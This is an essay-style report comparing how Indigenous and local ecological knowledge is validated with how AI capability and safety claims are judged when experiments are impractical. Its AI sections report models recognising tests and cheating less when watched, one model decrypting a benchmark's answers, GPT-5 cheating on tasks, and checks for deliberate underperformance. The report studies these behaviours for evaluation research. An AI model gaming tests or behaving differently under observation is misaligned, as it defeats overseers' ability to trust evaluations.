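# How traditional ecological knowledge is validated, and what that offers for judging AI claims that cannot be tested by experiment

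## What traditional ecological knowledge is and what it means to validate it

Traditional ecological knowledge (TEK) is the knowledge, practice and belief about living things and their environment that a community builds up through observation and passes down through generations. It includes where walruses rest, which plants will stun fish, and how heavily people can hunt a caribou herd before it collapses. People mostly learn it by listening to their elders and working beside them, and they seldom write it down. Biologists and wildlife managers have become more interested in TEK since the 1980s, and now use it in managing hunts and fisheries, in conservation, and in research on Arctic climate change.

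*Rediscovery of Traditional Ecological Knowledge as Adaptive Management* (Berkes, Colding and Folke, 2000) defines traditional ecological knowledge (TEK) as a "cumulative body of knowledge, practice, and belief" about how living beings, including humans, relate to one another and to their surroundings. Later researchers have borrowed this definition. TEK changes as conditions change, and it belongs to societies that have long used the same resources, many but not all of them Indigenous. For example, a hunter's statement that caribou cross a river at a certain bend is knowledge, a rule about how many to kill there is practice, and the conviction that people owe the animals respect is belief. Another hunter, or a biologist in an aircraft, could confirm or contradict the statement about the crossing. Nobody could do that for the conviction about respect, and questions of validation mostly concern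 statements like the one about the crossing.

Cree hunters in Canada learned one such lesson in the 1910s, when the caribou disappeared after what the Cree themselves regarded as a wasteful slaughter. The memory became part of their ethics and hunting rules, which elders were enforcing two generations later, in the 1980s. Few of the people hunting by then can have seen the slaughter, so most relied on their elders' account of it.

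### Tradition and lifetime experience

Local ecological knowledge (LEK) is what people, Indigenous or not, have learned about a place or species mostly within their own lifetimes. Berkes and colleagues cite the inshore cod fishers of Newfoundland, who had traditionally seen poor catches as natural and temporary. As the offshore fleet grew, the fishers began to realise that fishing itself could make a stock fail. They could not persuade the managers, who were preoccupied with the offshore fishery, and the entire stock collapsed. The fishers' recent experience had corrected a misleading traditional view, so older knowledge is not always better.

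Authors do not use the terms TEK and LEK consistently. *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science* (Huntington, 2000) applies "TEK" to any insight that comes from extensive observation of an area or a species, whether or not anyone handed it down. *Local Ecological Knowledge (LEK) in Interdisciplinary Research and Application* (Ruddle and Davis, 2013) treats the two terms as synonyms. *Differential loss of components of traditional ecological knowledge* (Turvey, Bryant and McClune, 2018) distinguishes them. The distinction is worth keeping because a person who reports a sighting may be mistaken about what was there, while a person who repeats a great-grandparent's account relies on the great-grandparent and everyone in between, most of whom are no longer there to question.

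Most interview studies record what people have seen in their own lifetimes, and few record old tradition. In 2015, Turvey and colleagues interviewed 709 people in villages around seven nature reserves on Hainan, an island in southern China, mainly about the villagers' own knowledge of local mammals. They added one open question, asking whether people had heard any stories about the Hainan gibbon, an ape that now survives in only one of the seven reserves, or anything else about it, such as uses. Only 99 people (14%) offered anything relevant, and most of them offered a single item. One question about one vanishing species cannot establish a general rate, but the result suggests that ordinary surveys record little tradition.

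A study in the Canadian Arctic had a similar balance. Martinez-Levasseur, Furgal and colleagues (2021), in *New migration and distribution patterns of Atlantic walruses*, interviewed 33 walrus hunters and elders in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec. The participants were between 35 and 85 years old, so their own observations reached back to the 1940s, and the researchers treated anything earlier as knowledge from ancestors. They labelled the combined knowledge "TEK/LEK" because the interviews contained both. Ruddle and Davis complain that many researchers are less careful and define local knowledge as passed down between generations without showing that it was. An elder's statement may be an old tradition or something the elder noticed fifteen years ago, and an interviewer has to ask which.

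A knowledge holder is someone the community recognises as knowing a given subject, place or species. Huntington advises researchers who do not know a community to let its members choose the knowledge holders. A community council can name the most knowledgeable people, or each person interviewed can suggest others until no new names come up. In Nunavik, the local hunters' associations and other residents identified the walrus experts, one of whom was not Inuk. The Hainan team mostly spoke to whomever they met while walking through a village, which is probably part of the reason they found little tradition.

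### Validation, reliability and truth

*Is Validation of Indigenous Ecological Knowledge a Disrespectful Process?* (Gratani, Butler and colleagues, 2011) begins with the dictionary definition of validating something, which is to check its accuracy or demonstrate its truth or value. For practical purposes, validation is any procedure for deciding whether a claim is dependable enough to act on. How dependable the claim must be depends on the action. A hunter deciding which island to try first can rely on a less well-supported claim than a board that is about to close a hunt.

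A check may also support only part of a claim. Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues (2014) point out in *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* that the validity of an instrument, of data, of a finding and of an explanation are separate matters. A hunter may be right that walruses now pass the village earlier in the summer and still be wrong about why. Ruddle and Davis found a similar gap in their research on fishing communities in Nova Scotia and Vietnam, where the fishers' knowledge was generally useful but missed key features of how the ecosystem worked.

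A procedure is reliable, in the narrow sense used here, if it would give the same answer again, even if that answer is false. Huntington imagines an interviewer who wants to know about herring and asks where the fish enter the bay. Locally, "fish" may mean salmon. Twenty people could then give the same answer, and give it again a year later, so the answer would be reliable even though it described salmon rather than herring.

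Beliefs about the gibbons of Hainan show the same thing over a much longer period. Local gazetteers, which are official histories of a district, contain the claim that a gibbon stiffens or falls ill if it touches the ground. Turvey and colleagues list eight dates between 1774 and 1935 when the claim appeared, and villagers told their team in 2015 that gibbons die if they come down from the trees. The claim is false, and the gazetteers also include a remark that people who kept gibbons sometimes put them on the ground, where they walked better than monkeys. Its survival for some 240 years is evidence that people passed it on faithfully, or that one compiler copied another, but it is not evidence about gibbons. There were other errors too. The researchers counted 37 reports of accurate natural history and 26 that were inaccurate or irrelevant.

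Measurement theory explains why repetition could not have helped. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using AI models as judges, sets out the usual distinction between random and systematic errors. Random errors scatter the answers and so reduce reliability. Systematic errors push all the answers the same way and so reduce validity, which is the degree to which a procedure measures what it is meant to measure. Asking more people, or asking the same people again, averages out random errors but leaves systematic errors unchanged.

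### Where support for a claim comes from

Communities that live by hunting and fishing had ways of sorting good claims from bad ones long before scientists asked about them. Tengö and colleagues describe a workshop in Guna Yala, Panama, where Indigenous and local representatives discussed these methods with scientists, officials and campaigners. Participants mentioned experiments, review by recognised experts, collective cross-examination of what someone has said, and ways of passing knowledge from one generation to the next.

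Most of this depends on three sources of support. One is first-hand observation, often repeated, by someone who knew what to look for. The second is faithful transmission, which a claim also needs when the observer is dead or absent. The account must have reached the present without losing or gaining anything important. The third is corroboration, which is support from a further witness or source, and here especially from another knowledge holder who knows the same place. The Nunavik researchers used corroboration quite strictly. In July 2014 they took their preliminary results back to the four communities, and 69% of the people they had interviewed came to group workshops to review them. The researchers kept only the areas and numbers that workshop participants could confirm. The few sightings they removed were mostly isolated ones, which the participants identified as errors.

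A fourth source is external comparison, which uses a different kind of evidence from the others, such as a wildlife survey or an experiment. Elders of the Malanbarra Yidinji, an Aboriginal clan in Queensland, wanted scientists to test the plants their people use as fishing poisons. They hoped to show government agencies that the plants could help control tilapia, an invasive fish. Gratani and colleagues, a team that included two of the elders, exposed 48 tilapia in laboratory tanks to two of the plants, each at two strengths. Every treated fish was visibly affected. One plant caused agitation, laboured breathing and immobility, and the other caused paralysis, after average delays of three to ten minutes depending on plant and dose. Fish in clean water behaved as before.

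The result supports the elders' claim that the plants stun fish. Because the test used only tilapia in a tank, it does not show how well the plants would clear tilapia from a river or how they would affect native species there. The elders said that the experience had put them in a stronger position with the agencies. Not everyone accepts, though, that TEK should have to pass a scientific test. Heatta, Hausner and Utsi (2025), in *The use of multiple evidence base methods to enrich climate change research*, observe that researchers who integrate TEK with science typically treat science as the final authority.

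### Claims about AI systems

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out how an AI system behaves. Evaluators typically give the system a set of tasks, record what it does, and score the results. A company or government may then use the scores to decide whether the system is fit for release. An evaluation is a controlled test if the evaluators set the conditions and can repeat the trial.

This report considers two kinds of claims about AI. A capability claim is about what a system can do, such as find a certain kind of security flaw in a program. A safety claim is that a system will not cause a given harm, such as deleting a user's files without permission. One well-documented success is enough to establish the capability claim, but no single trial can establish the safety claim. Even a thousand trials without harm may not have included the conditions that lead to it. People who map animals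 from hunters' reports face the same difficulty. Martinez-Levasseur and colleagues warn that walruses can appear to stay near the coast because the hunters do. They asked participants to mark the limits of the areas they knew, so that unfamiliar areas would not be mistaken for areas without walruses.

In AI evaluation, as in Hainan, a result can be reliable without being true. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, borrows its terms from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. An evaluation is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it properly measures the capability in question. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) includes a small demonstration with nineteen case descriptions from rheumatology. Two scores for the quality of treatment plans were largely consistent when the procedure was run twice, with correlations of 0.83 and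 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Repeating the procedure could not show whether the scores track good care or predict harm to patients. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), whether AI evaluations measure what they are said to measure has had limited attention in practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend ways of evaluating AI, concludes that results remain provisional and depend on context.

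People usually use controlled tests to judge claims about what AI systems can do and how safe they are, but in some cases these tests cost too much, take too long or cannot be run at all. The remaining evidence is then largely testimony from people who have used a system, built it or watched it at work. Hunters, herders and fishers have long had to act on testimony about animals, ice and land, and have developed ways of checking it. Could similar checks help to judge claims about AI systems? And how much should it count when several witnesses agree about a system?

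Researchers have brought Indigenous knowledge and AI together, but mostly with aims other than this report's. Much of the published work concerns ethics, consent and the control of data. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026), in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, want regulators to give legal force to two sets of principles under which communities decide what happens to their data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that making data open to everyone can still violate a people's collective authority over it. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, worked with Inuit partners on software that identifies how academic papers represent Indigenous knowledge, and designed it to respect the communities' control over that knowledge. Other work is more hopeful about AI. *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence* (Perera, Vidanaarachchi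 and colleagues, 2025) reviewed articles from 2012 to January 2023, and two of its four categories concerned ways AI can help to promote Indigenous knowledge.

*The five tests* (Munn, 2023) probably comes closest to an Indigenous method for evaluating AI. It takes five tests that the Māori scholar Hirini Moko Mead devised for new and contentious issues and applies them to AI systems. One test concerns tapu, the restrictions that surround sacred people, places and things. A facial recognition database that stores pictures of the dead among those of the living might fail it. The tests help a community decide whether a system is acceptable by Māori values, not whether a factual claim about the system is true. No published work appears to have applied the checks that knowledge holders use for claims about animals or ice to claims about AI, so the case for or against doing so has to be pieced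 together from two largely separate literatures.

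## AI claims that controlled tests cannot settle

Many claims about AI systems are easy to test. To find out whether a model can write a program that sorts a list, someone can ask for one and run it. Other claims are harder to put to a controlled test, because the event may be too rare, the effect too slow, the trial too dangerous or the cost too high. Developers may also replace the system before the trial ends, or the system may be able to distinguish a test from real use. Some of these obstacles make a test impossible, while others mean only that nobody has run one yet. The difference matters because testimony is a poor substitute for a test that someone could have run.

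### Six obstacles to a test

Suppose a company says that its coding agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a user's files without permission less than once in ten million tasks. Each trial of this claim is easy, but the company would need to run tens of millions of them. That is feasible if each trial takes seconds and a program can check the result, but not if each takes a day and a person has to check it.

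Researchers could test the claim that children who use an AI tutor from the age of eight can reason as well without help at eighteen as other children. But the trial would take ten years, and schools have to decide about AI tutors before then.

Some trials are too dangerous to run in full. To find out directly whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen that would start an epidemic, evaluators would have to let someone try. Responsible evaluators will only ever use harmless stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory technique or work with a benign microbe, so they will always have to rely on argument to judge what the results imply about the real task.

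To test whether AI has doubled the speed at which a company improves its models, the company could withdraw AI from a randomly chosen half of its researchers for a year. The main obstacle is that the company would probably fall behind its competitors. The researchers without AI would also benefit from what their colleagues discovered with it, so a clean comparison would need two companies.

A new version of an AI system can also come out before a trial of the old one ends. Suppose a trial tests whether a hospital using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, makes fewer prescribing errors over the following year. Anthropic released the next version only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Researchers could finish the trial if Anthropic kept the old model available, but the result would apply to the new one only if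 the two behaved alike, which would have to be shown separately.

A final example is the claim that a model does not cheat on programming tasks when it has no reason to think anyone is measuring its conduct. A test of this claim works only if the model cannot tell that it is being tested. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, so the claim is testable in principle, but newer models are better at spotting tests.

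### The arithmetic of rare failure

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen *n* trials without a failure can calculate how large *p* could be before the probability of that record falls below 5%, the conventional threshold. This limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about −ln 0.05, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

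After a thousand clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as three in a thousand. To support a claimed rate of one in ten million, the company with the coding agent would need about 30 million clean trials. If the agent failed once, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the company would need 47 million trials. At one minute each, 30 million trials would take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand machines.

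The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials of an AI system often are not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, usually runs a model six times on each of its tasks, or about 1,000 runs in total. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always succeeds at a task, the second to sixth runs add almost nothing to the first, so these 1,000 runs provide far less information than 1,000 independent trials.

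Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run, on average, for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait for a first failure to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

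Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA and published a journal version in 1993, also examined two ways around this. One is to keep removing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which the first version of a program failed on 98% of its inputs and the sixth on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if tests ran a thousand times faster than the program did in use.

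Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is then about one in a hundred million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. To show that the versions fail independently, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, but those joint failures are as rare as the failures the testers originally needed to measure. A developer who relies on a second AI model to catch the first one's mistakes faces the same problem.

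In Britain, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) about how little reliability anyone could demonstrate before a system went into use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that they had been responding to requirements for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours or cycles.

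This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 involves a kind of storage drive that the company never tested, and that the agent always deletes files on such drives. Its true failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, a thousand times the claimed rate, and 30 million clean trials would not have revealed it. Attackers can raise the failure rate further by finding inputs on which the system fails and using them repeatedly. Once the developer changes the model, the old trials are informative only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

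### What evaluators could measure in late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's staff measure length by estimating how long a skilled human needs for each task in a large set, mostly software tasks. For their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on new, harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they found horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

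The new tasks were necessary because the old ones had become too easy for the models. METR had warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works there, gave an example from March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because there were too few long tasks left that the model failed. But longer tasks are harder to calibrate, since someone has to find out how long they take a person. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

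Outside analysts have found METR's time horizon trend more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between one person and another, each horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks.

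A time horizon of about a working week at 50% reliability is strong evidence about capability, but it is little help in judging a safety claim, which concerns failures that may happen once in a million tasks. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability, which would require many more tasks and be more sensitive to any broken ones.

A program can also score the answers to most of METR's tasks, which isn't true of much real work. Developers can train models on any task that can be scored this way, which is one reason METR (2026) described it as hard to build such tests without overstating how models perform in real work. For the November update, METR added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable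 Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on this task too. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are still too few judgment tasks to measure this trend reliably.

Test results may not carry over fully to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on how their models perform at each company. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores and the companies may not define a task as METR does, but a gap this large would be hard to explain by measurement alone. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on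 work assigned by its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

METR has also had to judge a claim without a decisive test. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. Testing this properly would take two companies. METR instead spent months examining evidence inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that the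 company had already crossed it.

Readers cannot settle the disagreement themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's account of it. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

### Models that recognise tests

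Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best in its family. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

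A model's recognition that it is taking a capability test can directly invalidate the result. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Getting a right answer this way takes considerable skill, but not the skill BrowseComp is meant to measure.

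The worry with safety tests is that a model will behave well only while it thinks someone is checking, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave two Anthropic models a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

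OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect. Models did better when told the true purpose and worse when told a false one. The two results may be compatible, since peralice's added line revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured.

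A safety test can make a model look better or worse than it is, and evaluators often do not know which. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little about how those choices changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

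This obstacle may be less permanent than it looks. OpenAI can see both real use and test results, so it can measure the gap between them and has begun to track it. An outside evaluator without records of real use cannot do this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggests another approach. In all six models it examined, a simple statistical probe could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. An evaluator with access to the internals could therefore sometimes detect that a model had recognized a test, even if the model did not say so.

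### Arguing for safety without a decisive test

Regulators have had to decide without a decisive test before. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify that software.

AI developers increasingly deal with the problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from older industries, including defence, where contractors have to justify each software system with evidence about that system. The writer starts with the main claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe if we release it to the public", and divides it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. If the main claim follows from the narrower ones, a critic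 who rejects it has to say which of them is false or badly supported.

One common argument is that the model is not capable of the harm. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* makes this argument for Gemini models, on the grounds that a model that fails tests of the skills needed to deceive its developers is very unlikely to deceive them successfully in use. The argument depends on the tests bringing out the model's full skill. It will also become harder to make, because one of those skills is the model's ability to work out its own situation, which includes recognising a test.

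Once a model is capable of the harm, developers have to argue that it will not cause it or that someone would catch it in time. METR's assessment of GPT-5 shows what evidence such an argument can use. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many instances of the model cheating. METR then asked OpenAI a list of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

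Those answers are testimony from the company that wanted to release the model. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the primary evidence for safety cases across the industry, but even their results may mean little without testimony about how the developer trained the model or what it left out. Users and other outsiders could supply more testimony.

### Which obstacles wildlife observers share

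Hunters and wildlife biologists face four of these obstacles. A hunter may see a mass death of walruses once in a lifetime, or never. The Cree found that caribou can take generations to return after a slaughter, and nobody could responsibly wipe out a herd to learn how much hunting it can bear. Aerial surveys are expensive, and across much of the Arctic a biologist may get only a few days of observation a year, while hunters get hundreds.

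Test recognition by AI systems has only a weak counterpart in wildlife surveys. Animals notice observers, and a seal that dives when it hears an engine will be missing from the count, but it does not work out what the surveyor hopes to find and change its behaviour to match.

People who hold traditional ecological knowledge rarely see its subject replaced. Walruses in Nunavik have changed their routes since the 1940s, but the species is the same, and much of what an elder learned about them seventy years ago still applies. By contrast, someone who has worked with AI models for three years has watched a series of different systems, and may have used the current one for only a few weeks.

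## First-hand observation over many years

People do not always learn from long experience, so an elder who has watched walruses for seventy years is a good witness only if those years taught the elder something about walruses. As a young man in the Israeli army, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied commanders of firefighting companies, who had learned much more from their experience. They had seen so many fires that they could usually recognise a workable plan without comparing it with others.

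In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when a professional's judgment deserves trust. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

### When experience teaches

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled judgment needs an environment with valid cues, meaning noticeable signs that have a stable connection with what happens next. It also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. By asking about particular cases, researchers identified the cues the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then confirmed these cues with nurses at another hospital.

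Other experts have plenty of practice but no valid cues to learn. Highly educated political experts did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

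Much of what hunters know meets both conditions. A hunter who expects caribou to cross a river at a certain bend soon finds out whether they do, and may go without meat if they don't. He makes this kind of prediction many times in his life. But nothing comparable tests his opinion about why the herd is smaller than it was thirty years ago. The same person can therefore be very reliable about where caribou cross and much less so about why they have declined. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

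A stable subject helps too. An earlier review of professions, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, found expertise among judges of soil, grain and livestock, and poor performance among stockbrokers and court judges. It proposed that people learn more easily to judge things that stay the same.

Fazey, Fazey and colleagues (2006), in *The nature and role of experiential knowledge for environmental conservation*, estimate that it generally takes about ten years to become an expert. They add that people learn much better when they live within an ecosystem and see fairly directly what their own actions do to it, but warn that people are notoriously bad at learning about complex systems that keep changing. Since no two experts have had the same experiences, anyone who relies on an expert needs to know what that person has done and how closely it relates to the question.

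Years of hunting can be a poor measure of first-hand observation. *Collection and Analysis of Traditional Ecological Knowledge* (Ferguson and Messier, 1997) describes a project that compiled what Inuit hunters knew about caribou on southern Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, from about 1900 to 1994. Some of the men had made long trips inland to hunt caribou. Others had mainly hunted seals and shot caribou when they happened to meet them near the coast. A seal hunter might have spent as many years on the land as a caribou hunter, but his knowledge of caribou was usually fragmentary. Seal hunters were often the first to notice, though, when caribou returned to the coast after years of absence.

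### The habit of saying "I don't know"

In the summer of 2014, hunters from Ulukhaktok, a community of about 400 people in Canada's Northwest Territories, landed 33 beluga whales. Belugas had been rare there until about 2000, and the community had no tradition of hunting them. Researchers came the following summer to record what people had learned, and they kept hearing the sentence that became their paper's title, *We don't know anything about whales* (Collings, Pearce and Kann, 2018). Of the 31 Inuit they interviewed, only one, an elder in his eighties, claimed even modest expertise.

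The hunters did know things about whales. One man, aged 49, explained how to drive a whale from deep water into the shallows. Another, aged 81, said he knew the whales had come to feed, because he had watched them from a hill and knew their stomachs contained char, crabs and sometimes octopus. According to Collings and colleagues, people were reluctant to claim authority because they were still learning themselves, and few if any elders could confirm that they had learned correctly. When people in Ulukhaktok pass on something they have only been told, they usually mark it with a phrase such as "I heard about it".

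Inuit elders elsewhere have explained the reason for such caution. At a 1996 course on oral tradition in Iqaluit, Saullu Nakasuk said that people should not talk about something they know only from hearsay, because it is too easy to say something false. Pauloosie Angmalik agreed. If he had heard about a matter only once, he would say he knew nothing about it. If he repeated the story and someone else later told it correctly, he would look like a liar even though he had not meant to lie, and he had his reputation to think of.

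The caribou researchers on Baffin Island used a similar rule. They asked each hunter to say when he was repeating what other hunters had told him, and ranked every observation by its source. What a hunter had seen himself ranked highest, followed by what he had learned from the relatives who trained him, then reports from other hunters, and last speculation, meaning anything he had inferred from observations without confirming it. The researchers used reports from other hunters only with at least partial support from the two higher ranks, and did not use speculation about the location or number of caribou.

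Most of the hunters followed the rule without difficulty. Etuangat Aksayuk of Pangnirtung remembered seeing caribou on both the north and south shores of the Koukdjuak River in the summers between about 1916 and 1923. He said he did not know whether the animals had crossed the river, because he had never seen them crossing, though many people would conclude that they had.

This caution could fail when an interviewer asked a leading question. Many Inuit consider it impolite to question what another person presents as a fact, so a hunter asked whether caribou had migrated from one named place to another in a certain spring would usually say yes, sometimes without having seen it. In 1985 an interviewer in Cape Dorset got several hunters to agree that caribou made long seasonal migrations, although none of them said he had followed the animals all the way. Ferguson and Messier therefore checked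 the translated transcripts for badly worded questions and discarded the answers to them. They also advise against another researcher's proposed test, which is to ask informants plausible questions they could not answer and see who makes something up. Inuit hunters might fail the test because they were being polite rather than because they were unreliable, and an interviewer caught using it would lose everyone's trust.

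In Inuinnaqtun, the local language of Ulukhaktok, people say *nauna* ("I don't know") both when they don't know something and when they want to end a conversation without giving offence. Collings asked one man whether belugas can hear people talking about them, as other animals are believed to do. The man answered with a stern *nauna* and became agitated, and the interview soon ended. Collings and colleagues think he considered them unready for whatever he could have told them.

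Saying "I don't know" is informative only if people say it selectively. Aksayuk was sure about the shores and declined to guess about the crossing, which gives a listener some reason to believe him about the shores. His confidence alone would not have been a good guide, because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. They also observe that people in jobs with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, such as engineers and weather forecasters, usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Hunters who live with the results of their own mistakes may have learned to do the same. However, Ferguson and Messier recognised that they had probably discarded some reliable information because their informants tended to understate how certain they were.

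### Testing local knowledge of seabirds

Good conditions for learning are a reason to expect accurate knowledge, but they do not show that it is accurate. Gilchrist, Mallory and Merkel (2005), in *Can Local Ecological Knowledge Contribute to Wildlife Management?*, noted that several papers had discussed the benefits of local knowledge but few had examined its reliability. They gathered local knowledge about four seabird species and compared it with independent scientific studies of the same populations.

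Gilchrist and colleagues judged local knowledge useful for three of the four species. They also advised caution about basing management decisions mainly on such knowledge without scientific scrutiny, which drew critical replies. Four species are too few to show how often local knowledge is right. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that the accuracy of local knowledge will depend largely on the species, since someone who sees a bird once every few years has little chance to learn what is normal for it.

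A large change in a population is also much easier to notice than a small one. Suppose a hunter sees an average of 100 ducks a day, with a standard deviation of 40 because of weather and luck. Over a 25-day season, the hunter's average will typically be off by 40/√25, or 8 birds. The difference between two seasons will typically be off by about 11, since both averages contain errors. A 10% decline lowers the daily average by 10 birds, which is less than the difference that chance alone would typically produce. A 75% decline lowers it by 75, nearly seven times the difference expected from chance. This calculation assumes a perfect count every day, which nobody keeps from memory, so the actual errors would be larger.

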